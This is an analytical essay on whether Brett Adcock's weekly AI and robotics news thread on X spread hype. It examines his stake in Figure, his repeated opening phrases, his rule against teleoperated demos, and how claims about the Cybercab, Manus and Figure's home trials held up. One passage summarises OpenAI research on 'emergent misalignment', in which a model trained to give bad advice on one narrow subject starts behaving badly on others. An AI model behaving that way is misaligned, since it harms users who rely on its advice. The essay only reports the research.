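# Brett Adcock's weekly AI news thread on X and the question of hype

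## Who Brett Adcock is and how the weekly thread works

Brett Adcock is an American entrepreneur and the founder of Figure AI, a California company that builds humanoid robots to work in places designed for people. Through much of 2024 and 2025, he posted a weekly summary of AI and robotics news on X, where his handle is @adcock_brett. Each summary was a thread, a series of linked posts meant to be read in order. Most of the news came from other companies, but some came from Figure.

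The question is whether Adcock's weekly thread amplified hype, which here means presenting a technology as more capable, more certain or closer to being ready than the evidence supports. He could have fed hype by overstating the news himself or by relaying other people's overstatements to a larger audience in good faith.

### A reporter with a company in the race

Adcock grew up on a farm near Moweaqua, Illinois, and earned a business degree from the University of Florida in 2008. Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) calls him a serial founder, not a roboticist by training. In 2013 he co-founded Vettery, a website that matched job seekers with employers, and the Adecco Group bought it for $100 million five years later. In 2018 he co-founded Archer Aviation, which develops electric air taxis and went public in 2021. He founded Figure in May 2022 and hired engineers from Boston Dynamics,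 Tesla, Google DeepMind and Apple. He has since started Cover, which works on AI security technology to prevent school shootings, and Hark, which develops AI models and devices and raised $700 million in May 2026.

That makes him both a reporter of robotics news and a competitor in the industry. Boston Dynamics and Tesla, two of the firms he hired from, also build humanoid robots. Figure was very young when the series began. Sproule (2023), in *AI is up and walking*, profiled him for his old university in November of that year, just after Figure announced that its robot could walk. The earliest surviving weekly threads date from two months later. According to Modern Robotics, Figure's most recent valuation as of December 2026 was $39 billion.

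A founder in this position gains when investors, customers and job applicants believe that useful humanoid robots are close. In October 2025, Adcock told *Time* magazine that every home would have one within ten years. Good news about the field helps Figure, but good news about a particular rival may not, so a self-interested editor would have reason to promote humanoid robots in general and be grudging about Tesla's. Being an insider also has an advantage for a reporter, since someone whose company has spent a year getting a robot to walk should know better than most journalists which demonstrations are hard.

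### The thread of 24 August 2025

The weekly thread Adcock posted on Sunday 24 August 2025, the latest one known, is a good example of the format. It has 16 posts. In the first, Adcock lists companies with news that week. Thirteen news items follow, each in its own post of a few lines, and the fourth is an update on Figure. After the news he advertises jobs at Figure, and in the remaining post he asks readers to follow him and repost the thread.

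The opening list serves as a headline. People scrolling through X often see only the first post of a thread, so the company names have to give them a reason to open the rest.

Each item is only a few lines long, which is enough to say who announced what and perhaps include a figure. That leaves little room for what a sceptical reader would want to know about a robot video, such as how many attempts it took, whether anyone outside the company had seen the machine work, and whether a person was controlling it remotely. Such remote control, called teleoperation, can look exactly like autonomy on film. Any short news bulletin has the same problem, and an editor can still include a caveat, but the format does not encourage it. Every item also gets one post, whatever its importance, so readers have to work out for themselves which of the 13 matter.

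Adcock was relaying news from elsewhere in 12 of the items, but he was chief executive of Figure when he posted its update. He did not hide the connection. He posted under his own name, and the job advertisement further down the thread makes his interest plain. Still, a reader who stops after the fourth item has read Figure's account of itself in the same format as the news about its competitors.

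The Figure update, the advertisement and the request for followers make up three of the 16 posts. The last of these involves readers in spreading Adcock's posts. A repost shows his post to the reposter's followers, many of whom may not follow him, and they can repost it in turn.

### How long the series ran

The surviving record is incomplete because copies of the threads exist mainly on Thread Reader, a service that turns a thread into a single web page and keeps only those that users asked it to save. Readers presumably saved the threads they liked or found useful. The earliest weekly threads in the collection date from January 2024, but Adcock may have begun before that, and a week without a saved copy doesn't mean he skipped it. One thread every week from January 2024 to late August 2025 would total more than eighty.

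By 2025 the thread had settled at 16 to 19 posts. If three of those posts framed the news each time, as they did on 24 August, that left room for 13 to 16 items. A slow week fills about as many posts as a busy one, which makes news seem to arrive at a steady rate when it doesn't. It also means an editor has to include weaker items in slow weeks.

The latest known weekly thread is dated 24 August 2025. Fifteen months is a long gap, and Adcock may have stopped or moved the summary to another format. He may also have continued without anyone asking Thread Reader to save the threads. He did remain active in public debate. Modern Robotics reports that he spent the two weeks before 6 December 2026 challenging Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a rival robot, over what humanoid robots can really do.

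### How far the news travelled

Adcock's account had about 514,000 followers in June 2026, but this figure doesn't measure the thread's readership. It dates from ten months after the latest known thread, and the account may have gained many followers in that time. People also follow the head of a robot company for other reasons, such as videos of the robots, news of the business or his quarrels with Musk. A large share of his followers will also not have been looking at X on any given Sunday.

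View counts would be a better guide than follower counts, but none is on record for the weekly threads. X also counts views separately for each post, so the opening post's count would include everyone who scrolled past it and would be little help in estimating how many people reached the thirteenth item. Neither kind of figure can show whether readers believed what they read or responded to it, for example by buying shares, applying for a job or changing their minds about how soon robots would arrive. A follower count can establish only that Adcock has an audience, which he would need in order to amplify hype.

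There is better evidence that Adcock's posts reached people who had never opened his account. AINews, an email digest from the company Smol AI, labels each issue with the accounts whose posts it draws on or discusses. Adcock's label appears on 25 issues between May 2024 and June 2025. Five of them have titles that refer to the weekend, as one would expect if the editors were drawing on a Sunday thread.

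One of these issues, from August 2024, gives a fair idea of the kind of news the digest picked up. Its summary begins with Figure's new robot, Figure 02, and its work at a BMW plant, followed by a table tennis robot from Google DeepMind, Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot doing push-ups, and an autonomous dental robot said to have cut a two-hour procedure to 15 minutes. The summary does not link items to accounts, but it carries only four people's labels, and Adcock is the only one of them who makes robots, so he is the most likely source of these items. The digest's editors titled the issue "a quiet weekend", and 11 of the 25 issues have similar titles.

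Not all the labels refer to the weekly thread. The June 2025 issue, for instance, includes Adcock for a remark about speed as a competitive advantage, which is a founder's maxim rather than news. The count of 25 issues with his label is therefore an upper limit on how many of them used the thread.

The claim also gets shorter at each step. AINews credited the summary in one issue, from the turn of November and December 2024, to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An announcement could thus go from a company's press material to a few lines by Adcock, and then to part of a machine-written paragraph. The digest's summary of the dental robot, for example, doesn't name its maker or indicate who timed the procedure. Those details may have been lost at the last step or an earlier one, but either way a subscriber to the digest couldn't weigh the claim without looking for its origin.

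News aggregators also attached some of Adcock's posts to headlines, where readers can see a post as commentary on a story without seeing the thread around it. This is better evidence of his standing as a commentator than of the weekly thread's reach.

A 2024 article on the news site WebProNews comes closest to a full reprint, basing its whole story on one week's roundup. It includes quotations from Adcock that appear in none of the known threads. They may come from a video version of the roundup, but they are unverified until someone finds the original, so they can't be used to judge how he worded the news. The article does show that at least one outlet treated his selection of the week's events as news in itself.

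## What the wording and choice of news show

An editor can make a field look better than it is by using strong words or by picking flattering news. Adcock's words are easier to check than his choices, because enough of his opening posts survive to count how often he uses strong words.

### The opening posts

Eighteen weekly threads survive from the period between 13 April and 24 August 2025, which had twenty Sundays. Adcock opened nine with "Significant progress" and the other nine with "Another huge week" (once with "massive" instead of "huge"). The two phrases alternate strictly, so each opening depended on the one before it and readers could learn nothing from it about the week itself.

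It is hard to call any one of these openings false. AI was moving fast in 2025, and so many companies had something to announce that almost any week could be called "significant." The exaggeration comes from repetition. From April to August, Adcock described every week as remarkable, including any that were uneventful. If he had called only three of the 18 weeks huge, readers could have used the openings to decide which threads to read.

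Strict alternation also looks like a template, though, which makes it weak evidence of what Adcock thought. He may have chosen each item carefully and given the first line little thought. The sample is also incomplete and covers only one spring and summer.

Figure appears in nine of the same 18 opening lists. That is a lot for one robot maker in a summary of all AI and robotics, but Figure may have had a lot to announce, and Adcock would have known about all of it. Without a similar count for Tesla or OpenAI, the number isn't enough to establish favouritism. Still, in half of these weeks, people who saw only the first post saw Figure among the companies that had made news.

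Adcock sometimes described Figure's work much more plainly. On 17 August 2025, the day of a weekly thread, he posted an update that The AI Alchemist's newsletter reprinted in *American Design, Humanoids, & AI Sleep*. He wrote that Figure had demonstrated that its robot could fold laundry. The robot had used new data but the same version of Helix that it used for logistics work. Helix is Figure's in-house AI model, which turns camera images and spoken instructions into robot movement. He added that Figure's factory had just finished its hundredth battery pack for the next robot.

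The update contains no praise, except perhaps the verb "solve", which Adcock used for what the robot does with logistics tasks. He wrote "we" and "our humanoid", which made it clear that he was not an outsider. He left out how long the folding took and how often it failed. In this case, the newsletter writer who passed on the news made it sound bigger than Adcock had, adding, "The line between science fiction and reality is blurring fast!"

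### The same week in Import AI

Selection is harder to judge because readers can't see what an editor turned down. One way to assess it is to compare what someone else chose in the same week. Jack Clark, who writes the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, makes a fair comparison because he too has a company in the field, having co-founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Import AI 421* (Clark, 2025) came out on 21 July, the day after one of Adcock's weekly threads, and the two have no items in common.

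Clark covered four subjects at length. The first was a paper on the technical tools needed to slow or stop AI progress, including ways to track chips, inspect data centres and prevent the theft of trained models. It came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The second was a paper by legal scholars who want advanced AI systems to have limited rights, such as the right to make contracts and hold property. He then reviewed Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Finally, he discussed OpenAI's research on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to give bad advice on one narrow subject, such as car maintenance, starts to behave badly on others. OpenAI found that a small amount of further training could reverse the effect.

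Adcock covered none of this that week, and Clark did not mention robots or who had raised money.

Part of the difference comes from the kind of publication each man was writing. Adcock summarised the week's events, while Clark picks papers that interest him and isn't strict about dates. OpenAI had published its misalignment research in June. Moonshot had released Kimi K2 in the second week of July, so Adcock could have reported Kimi K2 a week earlier. A paper about how to halt AI is also less of an event than a new robot. Most announcements come from companies with something to sell, so an editor who looks for announcements will mostly find those companies, whatever the editor's own opinions. This may explain more of the thread's cheerfulness than Adcock's temperament does.

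Kimi K2 is the most useful of the four for judging how Adcock might have handled a product launch. Clark was impressed and called it the most powerful model whose weights anyone could download. But he also compared it with its competitors on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs. Kimi K2 scored 65.8, against 72.5 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and 54.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. He concluded that it was a few months behind the best American models and noted that heavy demand was slowing it down. Most of this would fit in a single post on X, which has room for a score, a rival's score and a sentence on what they mean.

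Clark's issue is not sober throughout. The paper on AI rights assumes machines that can compete with people at a broad range of tasks, and it predicts enormous economic growth once they arrive. Clark calls the paper provocative, but he doesn't ask how likely such machines are or when they might exist. He also warns that without such ideas, a tiny group with supercomputers could end up consuming much of the world economy. Writers who fear a technology can overstate its powers as easily as those who sell it, so more items about risk would have made Adcock's thread broader but not necessarily less prone to hype.

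The comparison covers only one week, and another week might have produced some overlap. It shows what a reader of the thread could miss, but not that Adcock avoided risk as a matter of policy.

### Adcock's caveats and his rule on teleoperation

Adcock did sometimes add a warning, which an editor who only wanted to cheer would have left out. When he reported on Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels from Stanford University, he noted that a person had controlled its cooking remotely. That was the most important thing to know about the video, because cooking with a person moving the robot's arms mainly shows that the hardware is good enough, while cooking a meal by itself would be a breakthrough. In another thread he called glasses that can recognise people's faces a "wake-up call for privacy concerns".

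He went further on 23 February 2025, when he said he would exclude teleoperated robots that their makers passed off as autonomous. That wording still allowed him to include a robot like Mobile ALOHA if its makers were open about the operator.

The problem was real, as Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots showed. In October 2024, they mingled with guests and served drinks at a Tesla event called "We, Robot", where Elon Musk said that Optimus would be the biggest product ever. *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (Axios, 2024) then reported that people had been helping to operate the robots. Doubts about Optimus continued long after Adcock announced his rule. One of the robots fell over while handing out bottles of water in Miami in December 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, reported that this and other incidents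 had led people to question how autonomous the robots were.

The rule kept Adcock's readers from being misled by videos of robots with hidden operators, and it also helped Figure. The company had launched Helix on 20 February 2025, three days before Adcock announced the rule. With Helix, Figure claimed to have a robot that acts on its own, and that claim would be less impressive if a competitor could unfairly win the same praise with a hidden operator.

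An honest motive would explain the timing just as well as a selfish one. People who have spent months getting a robot to work without an operator are likely to be annoyed by those who fake it. Adcock's thread of 13 October 2024, posted a few days after the Tesla event, counts slightly against the selfish reading, because he didn't mention the human operators, who were an embarrassment to a direct competitor. Axios reported on them four days later, so he may not have known, but an editor looking for ways to run Tesla down would have had a good reason to find out.

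How fairly Adcock applied the rule is a more useful question than why he made it, but readers can't tell from the threads, because the robots he excluded don't appear there. If he dropped a competitor's genuine demonstration because he wrongly suspected that a person was operating the robot, readers would not have known anything was missing. He also had to judge from videos, much as they did, except with Figure, where he had inside knowledge and a stake in the answer.

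Readers had no independent check on Figure either. In November 2026 Musk said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged, citing a robot that could no longer find an apple after someone moved the table. Adcock replied with a 41-second clip of a Figure robot finding the apple, which he described as "zero shot and fully autonomous", meaning in part that the robot had not trained on that particular task. Modern Robotics, which reported the exchange, also notes that nobody outside Figure has tested its home demonstrations. The clip may have been what Adcock said it was, but viewers had to take his word for it, and his rule of February 2025 had required the same kind of trust.

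### Whether Adcock is an accelerationist

Readers could take Adcock for an accelerationist because his thread celebrates progress every week. Accelerationists believe that faster AI development is good and that nobody should deliberately slow it down, and some belong to the online movement "effective accelerationism", or "e/acc". If Adcock were campaigning against any slowdown, his choice of news might be part of the campaign.

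People use the word "accelerationist" loosely. The investor Songyee Yoon told Marketplace (2025), an American business news programme, that there are degrees of accelerationism and that most people in technology want AI to get better in some way. In that weak sense, Adcock is an accelerationist, and so is almost everyone he reported on.

The stronger sense involves an argument and usually a political demand. In his manifesto on technology, the investor Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called this a form of murder. 404 Media, a technology news site, placed him at the extreme end of the e/acc movement and noted that he had put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle. Leicht, in *Failing the Future*, describes the political demand as asking the government not to interfere with AI. His clearest example is the attempt to stop American states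 from passing AI laws while offering no federal law instead.

Adcock's best-known statement about speed is a post from 4 March 2024 that calls the rate of progress the only true competitive advantage. This is advice about running a company. A competitive advantage is relative, so the fastest firm would still have one if the whole industry moved at half its present pace. Someone could agree with the post and still support a law that slows every company equally.

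In the same post, Adcock wrote that sharing progress in public helps a company with hiring, fundraising and sales. He offered this as a reason for founders to post, and his weekly thread, with its Figure update and job advertisement, follows the advice closely. This does not amount to a plan to exaggerate, since accurate news can also attract engineers and investors. But he said openly what he expected to gain from posting, and readers have good reason to keep that in mind when judging whether the thread is hype.

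Some posts from November 2023 come closer to accelerationism. OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days after a revolt by staff and investors. During the crisis Adcock posted against independent directors, the board members who don't work for the company, and described them as "TERRIFIED of risk".

Founders often complain that outside directors are too cautious, usually about money or reputation. OpenAI was unusual because its board controlled a non-profit whose stated purpose was to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and its directors were supposed to be able to put that purpose ahead of the business. Weaker independent directors would have meant one less check on OpenAI, whether or not Adcock was thinking about dangerous AI when he wrote. His posts show impatience with oversight by outside directors, but he doesn't argue in them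 that AI in general should go faster.

Adcock is not known to have made a statement for or against e/acc or AI regulation, although there may be one that is hard to find. The closest he is known to have come to discussing catastrophic risk was in a New Atlas interview, *Getting philosophical with future robot overlord Brett Adcock*, about a year after he founded Figure. He said that the world was rushing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, and that "it feels like it's unstoppable at this point".

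Adcock was mostly optimistic about where this would lead. He expected robots to make goods cheaper and physical work optional, and thought society would almost certainly need some form of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In the short term, he expected robots to fill jobs that employers couldn't find people for. The interviewer then suggested that if human labour loses its value, workers can no longer strike, and the owners of the robots may end up with all the power. Adcock didn't really address this, replying that things were changing so fast that "it feels like we're living in a blur".

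When the interviewer asked how to prevent the worst outcomes, Adcock said he didn't know and suggested good intentions. He added that a good future was "not always guaranteed" and that people had a moral obligation to bring one about. He also said Figure would never do military work, even though he thought humanoid robots would be well suited to war. Andreessen would have answered that the worst outcome is delay. Adcock comes across as an optimist who hadn't thought far about what could go wrong and was candid about it.

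Adcock's remark that AI is unstoppable is a prediction, and a person can accept it without taking the moral position that nobody should stop AI, or the reverse. But the prediction can also discourage attempts to stop AI, because there is little point in debating a slowdown that can't happen. The MIRI paper that Clark covered in July 2025 directly answers this kind of fatalism by treating stopping AI as a practical problem and listing the equipment needed. Clark agreed with Adcock that society couldn't stop AI at the time, but he thought it should acquire the ability. Adcock concluded instead that people should try to make the result a good one.

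More recently Adcock has set conditions on his own product. He said in November 2026 that he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, though he couldn't promise it. Modern Robotics reports that he would sell robots to consumers only after Figure had proved them safe and reliable. Figure has commercial reasons to say this, and its former head of product safety disputes its record in a lawsuit. Even so, by saying sales should wait for proof of safety, Adcock accepts, at least in principle, that there are good reasons to go slower.

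## How the reported claims turned out

One way to test the weekly thread for hype is to check whether the claims in it held up. The test is imperfect because hype means going beyond the evidence, and a reckless forecast can come true by luck while a careful one fails. But if the claims an editor passes on keep falling short, the evidence for them was probably weaker than he made it look.

Some claims are also much easier to get right than others. Hundreds of people see a company unveil a car, but it is harder for outsiders to establish how well the car drives, and even the company can only guess when it will go on sale. A single news item can contain all three kinds of claim.

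### Tesla and Amazon in October 2024

In one of the 11 news items in his thread of 13 October 2024, Adcock reported on the robotaxi that Tesla had just unveiled, which was to go into production in 2026 and cost less than $30,000. There was good reason to doubt this, because Musk had predicted in 2019 that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road by the end of 2020, and there were none.

This time the forecast held. On 13 November 2026 Tesla announced that selected customers could buy the car, called the Cybercab, for $29,990, which was $10 below the predicted limit of $30,000. Levin, in *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To 'Select Customers' At $29,990*, noted that it was the cheapest vehicle Tesla had ever sold, and that nobody knew when or whether the general public would be able to buy one.

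The price excludes a mandatory subscription, as Potter reports in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*. The standard version of the car has no steering wheel or pedals, so it is useless without Tesla's self-driving service, which costs $299 a month after the first month, or about $17,600 over five years. The car also drives only in the parts of Texas and Florida where Tesla already runs its taxi service, and the first deliveries were due in December 2026. *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that even Musk considers the monthly fee too high.

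Taken literally, the 2024 forecast was right about the date and the price, but readers who pictured a $30,000 car that could drive its owner anywhere were wrong. Adcock could hardly have known about the subscription two years ahead, but he could have known about Musk's record, which readers needed to judge the forecast.

At the same event, Musk said that Optimus should eventually cost between $20,000 and $30,000. In November 2026, Modern Robotics reports, he was promising an "authentic" demonstration of the robot within a month or two, so a firm price for a working product still looks some way off. His estimate isn't absurd, since Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, found the rival company 1X taking orders for its home robot, NEO, at $20,000. But 1X also offers customers remote supervision by a person for chores NEO can't manage, which adds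 a labor cost.

Adcock reported eight "new" robot systems from Amazon in the week that the company showed off a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, where eight kinds of robotic system work together. Amazon had already announced several of them. It announced Proteus, a robot that moves carts around the floor, and Cardinal, an arm that lifts packages, in June 2022. Sparrow, which picks out individual products, followed that November, and the storage system Sequoia in October 2023. The new part was the warehouse that combined them. That was an engineering achievement, but a reader who took "new" literally would have thought that Amazon had just introduced all eight systems.

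Nothing in these items was made up. The errors are small, and they all make the news sound bigger, as most company announcements tend to. But three claims from two companies are too few to show how reliable the whole thread was, and claims with a price or a date are the most likely to be proved wrong.

### Manus

In the thread of 9 March 2025, Adcock described Manus, from the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect, as a "fully autonomous AI agent" with state-of-the-art results. An agent is an AI program that carries out a multi-step task, such as planning and booking a trip, without instructions for each step. The results were the company's own scores on GAIA, a set of questions that an AI assistant can answer only by searching the web and using other tools.

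The wording was close to the company's own. Two days later, Fortune (2025) reported that the company's chief scientist, Yichao Ji, had called the product "truly autonomous". By then a promotional video had gone viral and people were scrambling for invitations. According to an article on the site Globeistan, under 1% of the waiting list had access, and Manus ran on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and versions of Alibaba's Qwen. This reliance makes Manus less of a rival to the leading laboratories than the excitement suggested, but it doesn't make it a fraud, since getting several models to work together is much of the difficulty in building an agent.

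The people who did get access had mixed experiences. On the same Sunday as Adcock's thread, Kyle Wiggers published a TechCrunch article headlined "Manus probably isn't China's second 'DeepSeek moment'". DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had shaken American technology firms that January with its cheap and capable model. Wiggers reported that early users were running into error messages and endless loops. In his own tests, Manus crashed when he asked it to order a fried chicken sandwich, and it failed to book him a flight or a restaurant table. The NZ Herald contrasted reports like these with the company's examples of what Manus could do, which included buying property in New York.

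A program that gets stuck in a loop needs someone to stop it, so it isn't fully autonomous in any useful sense. Adcock may not have seen the TechCrunch article before he posted, but invitations were already scarce, which was reason enough to treat the claim as the company's own opinion.

Repeating a claim accurately can still mislead readers. On 9 March, the makers of Manus were calling it fully autonomous, but hardly anyone outside the company had been able to check. If a post leaves out who made the claim, it presents the claim as a fact about the software. Readers may also assume that Adcock, who runs an AI company, has looked into what he passes on, which makes the claim seem better supported even though nobody has tested it.

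Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore, and at the end of December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators then began to review the deal. The offer suggests that the people who saw promise in Manus in its first week had good judgement. However, it is only weak evidence that the program could work unsupervised at the time, because a buyer also pays for customers, staff and prospects.

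### Figure's robot in the home

Adcock could check news about Figure himself. On 2 March 2025 he wrote in the thread that the company had brought forward its plans for the home by two years and would begin alpha testing in homes that year. Alpha testing is the first trial of an unfinished product, usually with a few users who expect faults.

In July 2025 Adcock posted a video of a Figure robot doing laundry. The video showed only one chore, and his later roadmap put alpha testing in 2026. Metatrends' *Figure's General Purpose Robot*, an enthusiastic account of the company's plans, describes this testing as a small number of robots doing long stretches of cleaning and tidying. The goal for 2026 was for a robot to do useful work in an unfamiliar home for days with little human help. Asked when people could buy one, Adcock answered "Not yet" and said he wouldn't "ship slop".

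Adcock had told readers of the thread that the test would happen in 2025, but it appears to have slipped by about a year. If bringing the plan forward by two years meant moving it from 2027 to 2025, 2026 was still earlier than Figure had first intended.

The robots did improve in the meantime. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes, to build a huge collection of training data. The company had already taught its robots to navigate cluttered rooms by training them only on video filmed from a person's point of view. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, reported that in January 2026 a robot emptied and refilled a dishwasher in four minutes, a job with 61 separate actions. The next task was tidying a living room, which Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* describes as hard because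 things lie in unpredictable places, furniture leaves only narrow gaps, and towels and pillows change shape when a robot picks them up.

All of these were demonstrations, which don't show how often a robot fails. In September 2026 Figure finally published a success rate. It had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels, using the new Helix 2.5. The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%.

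Figure scored the trials strictly. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, from Tencent's technology news service, reports that a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the living room test. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial counted as a failure. Figure also checked that the toys, towels and bedding hadn't appeared in the training data for the three chores. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, adds that the evaluation was blind. These conditions are better than those in most robot videos, but Figure ran the trials itself and nobody outside the company has repeated them.

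Figure called the result "zero-shot", meaning that the robots had never seen these homes or objects. They had practised all three chores elsewhere. Testing them in unfamiliar homes is still the right approach, because a household robot that needed retraining for every new home or object would be of little use. But the 56% success rate covers only three chores Figure had prepared for, and the rate for a chore chosen by the homeowner could be much lower.

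Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, overstated the result by writing that the robot's success rate had leapt from 9% to 56% a month into an expensive data-collection plan. Both numbers are correct, but the robot had not been at 9% a month earlier. That score came from a comparison model, which Figure trained on the same examples of the three chores but without Index, its large collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. The experiment is a good way to measure how much Index helps, but it doesn't show how much Figure's robots had improved since the previous version, Helix 02. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 achieved the same success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had in a single place where Figure had collected data beforehand. The improvement was in being able to work somewhere new, which matters a great deal for a home robot.

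Adcock's announcement was accurate but left out the most useful figure. In three posts on 17 September, Adcock (2026) called work in unseen places "the holy grail for robotics" and said the robots were doing tasks in the rented homes "without any new training". None of the posts gives a success rate in its text. The third links to Figure's detailed write-up, but an archived copy shows that post had 38,900 views, compared with 1.4 million for the first, so most people who saw the news probably never saw the 56% figure. To his credit, Adcock also posted four hours of footage, which is far harder to stage than a short clip. Salvador also notes that Figure cautioned that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

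Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* that two months later Adcock told his staff, and then X, that Figure might have created "baby AGI", a first faint sign of general intelligence in a robot. He considered it the most important moment of his career in robotics. By then the company had built its thousandth Figure 03, at a cost 90% below that of the previous model. Someone could in principle check these two manufacturing claims against production and cost records, but nobody has agreed on what would count as baby AGI.

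Adcock hoped that month that a robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, but the September result was far short of that. By rough arithmetic, a robot that succeeds at 56% of its chores would complete three in a row less than one time in five. Koetsier wondered in September whether Figure could reach 95% in a few more months, but even at that rate the robot would complete ten in a row only about 60% of the time. It would need a success rate of about 99% to have a 90% chance of completing all ten. These figures assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and they don't count retries, which would often be possible. Even with retries, several hours of dependable work would require a much better robot than one that fails at nearly half its chores.

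The target has also moved. The goal for 2026 was days of useful work in an unfamiliar home, but by November Adcock was hoping for hours by about May 2027. His wording was more careful than in the March 2025 thread, where he had presented what was then the new schedule as a company decision rather than a hope.

### Did enthusiasm about AI models age better?

Dismissing all the excitement about AI in early 2025 would have been a worse mistake than Adcock's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, were among the furthest off. The general public also did badly, while AI experts came closer but still expected too little progress.

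Todd's estimates of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026, which assumed that existing trends would continue, also turned out to be too cautious. When he argued in 2025 that AI might match human abilities by 2030, critics accused him of falling for the hype of AI company leaders, so he has an interest in showing that the hype was justified. He graded his own forecasts along with the rest, but admitting that he had expected too little does not weaken his case.

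Company leaders were the exception in being a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to 18 months. If that held for robots, Adcock's hope for them in the home would come true between May 2027 and May 2028. But Todd's evidence is mainly about software, and robots may well take longer.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict him. By September 2026 this anonymous website had settled five forecasts and judged only one correct, the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be the least cautious, and it counts a forecast as failed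 even if it comes true soon after its deadline. AI can progress faster than most people expect and still miss the dates set by its most excited supporters.

Adcock correctly predicted where AI video was going, but he got the date wrong. In January 2024 he forecast "text-to-movie in 2024", meaning that a person could type a description and get a movie back. Within weeks OpenAI showed Sora, a model that made realistic video from a written description. When the company released Sora to the public that December, its clips could be no longer than 20 seconds.

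The enthusiasm may therefore have been justified for models but not for robots. One plausible reason is that a company can release a better model to millions of people in a day, while a better robot has to be manufactured, work safely near children and withstand use. Outsiders can also test a new model within hours, so they can quickly expose a false claim about it.

The cases don't divide neatly between machines and software, though. Tesla met its date and price for the Cybercab, a machine, while the software product Manus fell short of its description on the day Adcock posted it. His film forecast was also about an AI model. General optimism about AI's direction proved more accurate than specific claims about what a product could already do or when it would arrive, and the weekly thread was mostly product news.

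The few claims discussed here don't show how often the thread was wrong. Eighty weekly threads with a dozen items each would contain nearly a thousand items, and these few include some of the boldest. Estimating an error rate would require checking a random sample of items from the surviving threads, including the many dull ones that were probably correct.

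## What critics and defenders say

No named critic appears to have attacked the weekly thread itself, though journalists have questioned how Adcock describes Figure's robots, and other writers have complained about AI hype on social media.

The lack of criticism is only weak evidence that the thread was accurate. A summary of other companies' announcements rarely draws criticism, because a reader annoyed by an inflated claim about Manus will usually blame Manus. Readers who found the thread's tone too excited could stop following it without saying why. Some may have objected in replies on X, which are hard to search. Nobody prominent seems to have defended the thread in writing either, although AINews and WebProNews evidently found Adcock's posts useful.

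### The case against AI roundups

In *the ai backlash backlash*, the newsletter writer Max Read recalls a Twitter full of self-promoters predicting that AI would wipe out the bottom third of performers in computer jobs within 24 months. The transformation did not arrive by the earliest promised dates, and many of the AI products people saw were useless. Read says a backlash as strong as the hype followed.

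Adcock doesn't fit this description well, since his thread was mostly product news and he has built several companies. But a backlash would be a problem for him too, because people who have heard too many inflated claims may stop believing accurate ones, including those about his robots.

Carette (2026), in *The Influentists*, looks at people closer to Adcock's position, insiders whose expertise makes others believe them. The main example is a 2 January 2026 post by Jaana Dogan, a respected Google engineer. She wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had taken an hour to generate, from a description of the problem, what Google engineers had built the year before. Two days later she explained that the team had already built several versions and that she had prompted the agent with the best surviving ideas. Carette adds that the result was a proof of concept, far from ready for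 real use.

Carette uses the word "influentists" for technical people who spread unproven or misleading claims to large audiences, a practice Carette calls "hype first and context later." Carette says they treat a personal anecdote as a general truth, rarely share the code or data others would need to repeat the result, and word their claims vaguely enough to retreat to a "clarification" when challenged. One of Carette's examples is Galen Hunt, a Microsoft engineer who announced a goal of using AI to rewrite the company's huge C and C++ codebases in another language by 2030, then explained that it was a research project. Carette worries that junior developers who read such posts will think they are failing because they can't do a year's work in an hour.

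hapticpaper's *The Influentists* (2026) called the essay "a useful antidote". But a few chosen examples can't show how common the behaviour is. Carette's claim that a truly revolutionary tool wouldn't need a viral thread is also too strong, because people have to hear about even a good tool before they can try it. And since Todd found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress, a dramatic post about a coding agent may be badly supported but still right about the direction of progress.

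Adcock was an insider with a large audience, but in the thread he mostly relayed other people's claims. Some were specific enough to be proved wrong, such as the price of Tesla's robotaxi. His later talk of "baby AGI" is closer to what Carette had in mind, but it came more than a year after the latest known thread.

In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied hype more systematically, using company websites for chatbots, blog posts and interviews by prominent Silicon Valley figures, and *New York Times* articles. He found that privileged "hypers" and a media frenzy together drove the excitement. Adcock was both a promoter and a publisher of news, so his reports on Figure reached readers without going through a journalist. But Bareis did not study X or robots, so his findings can't show how much influence the thread had.

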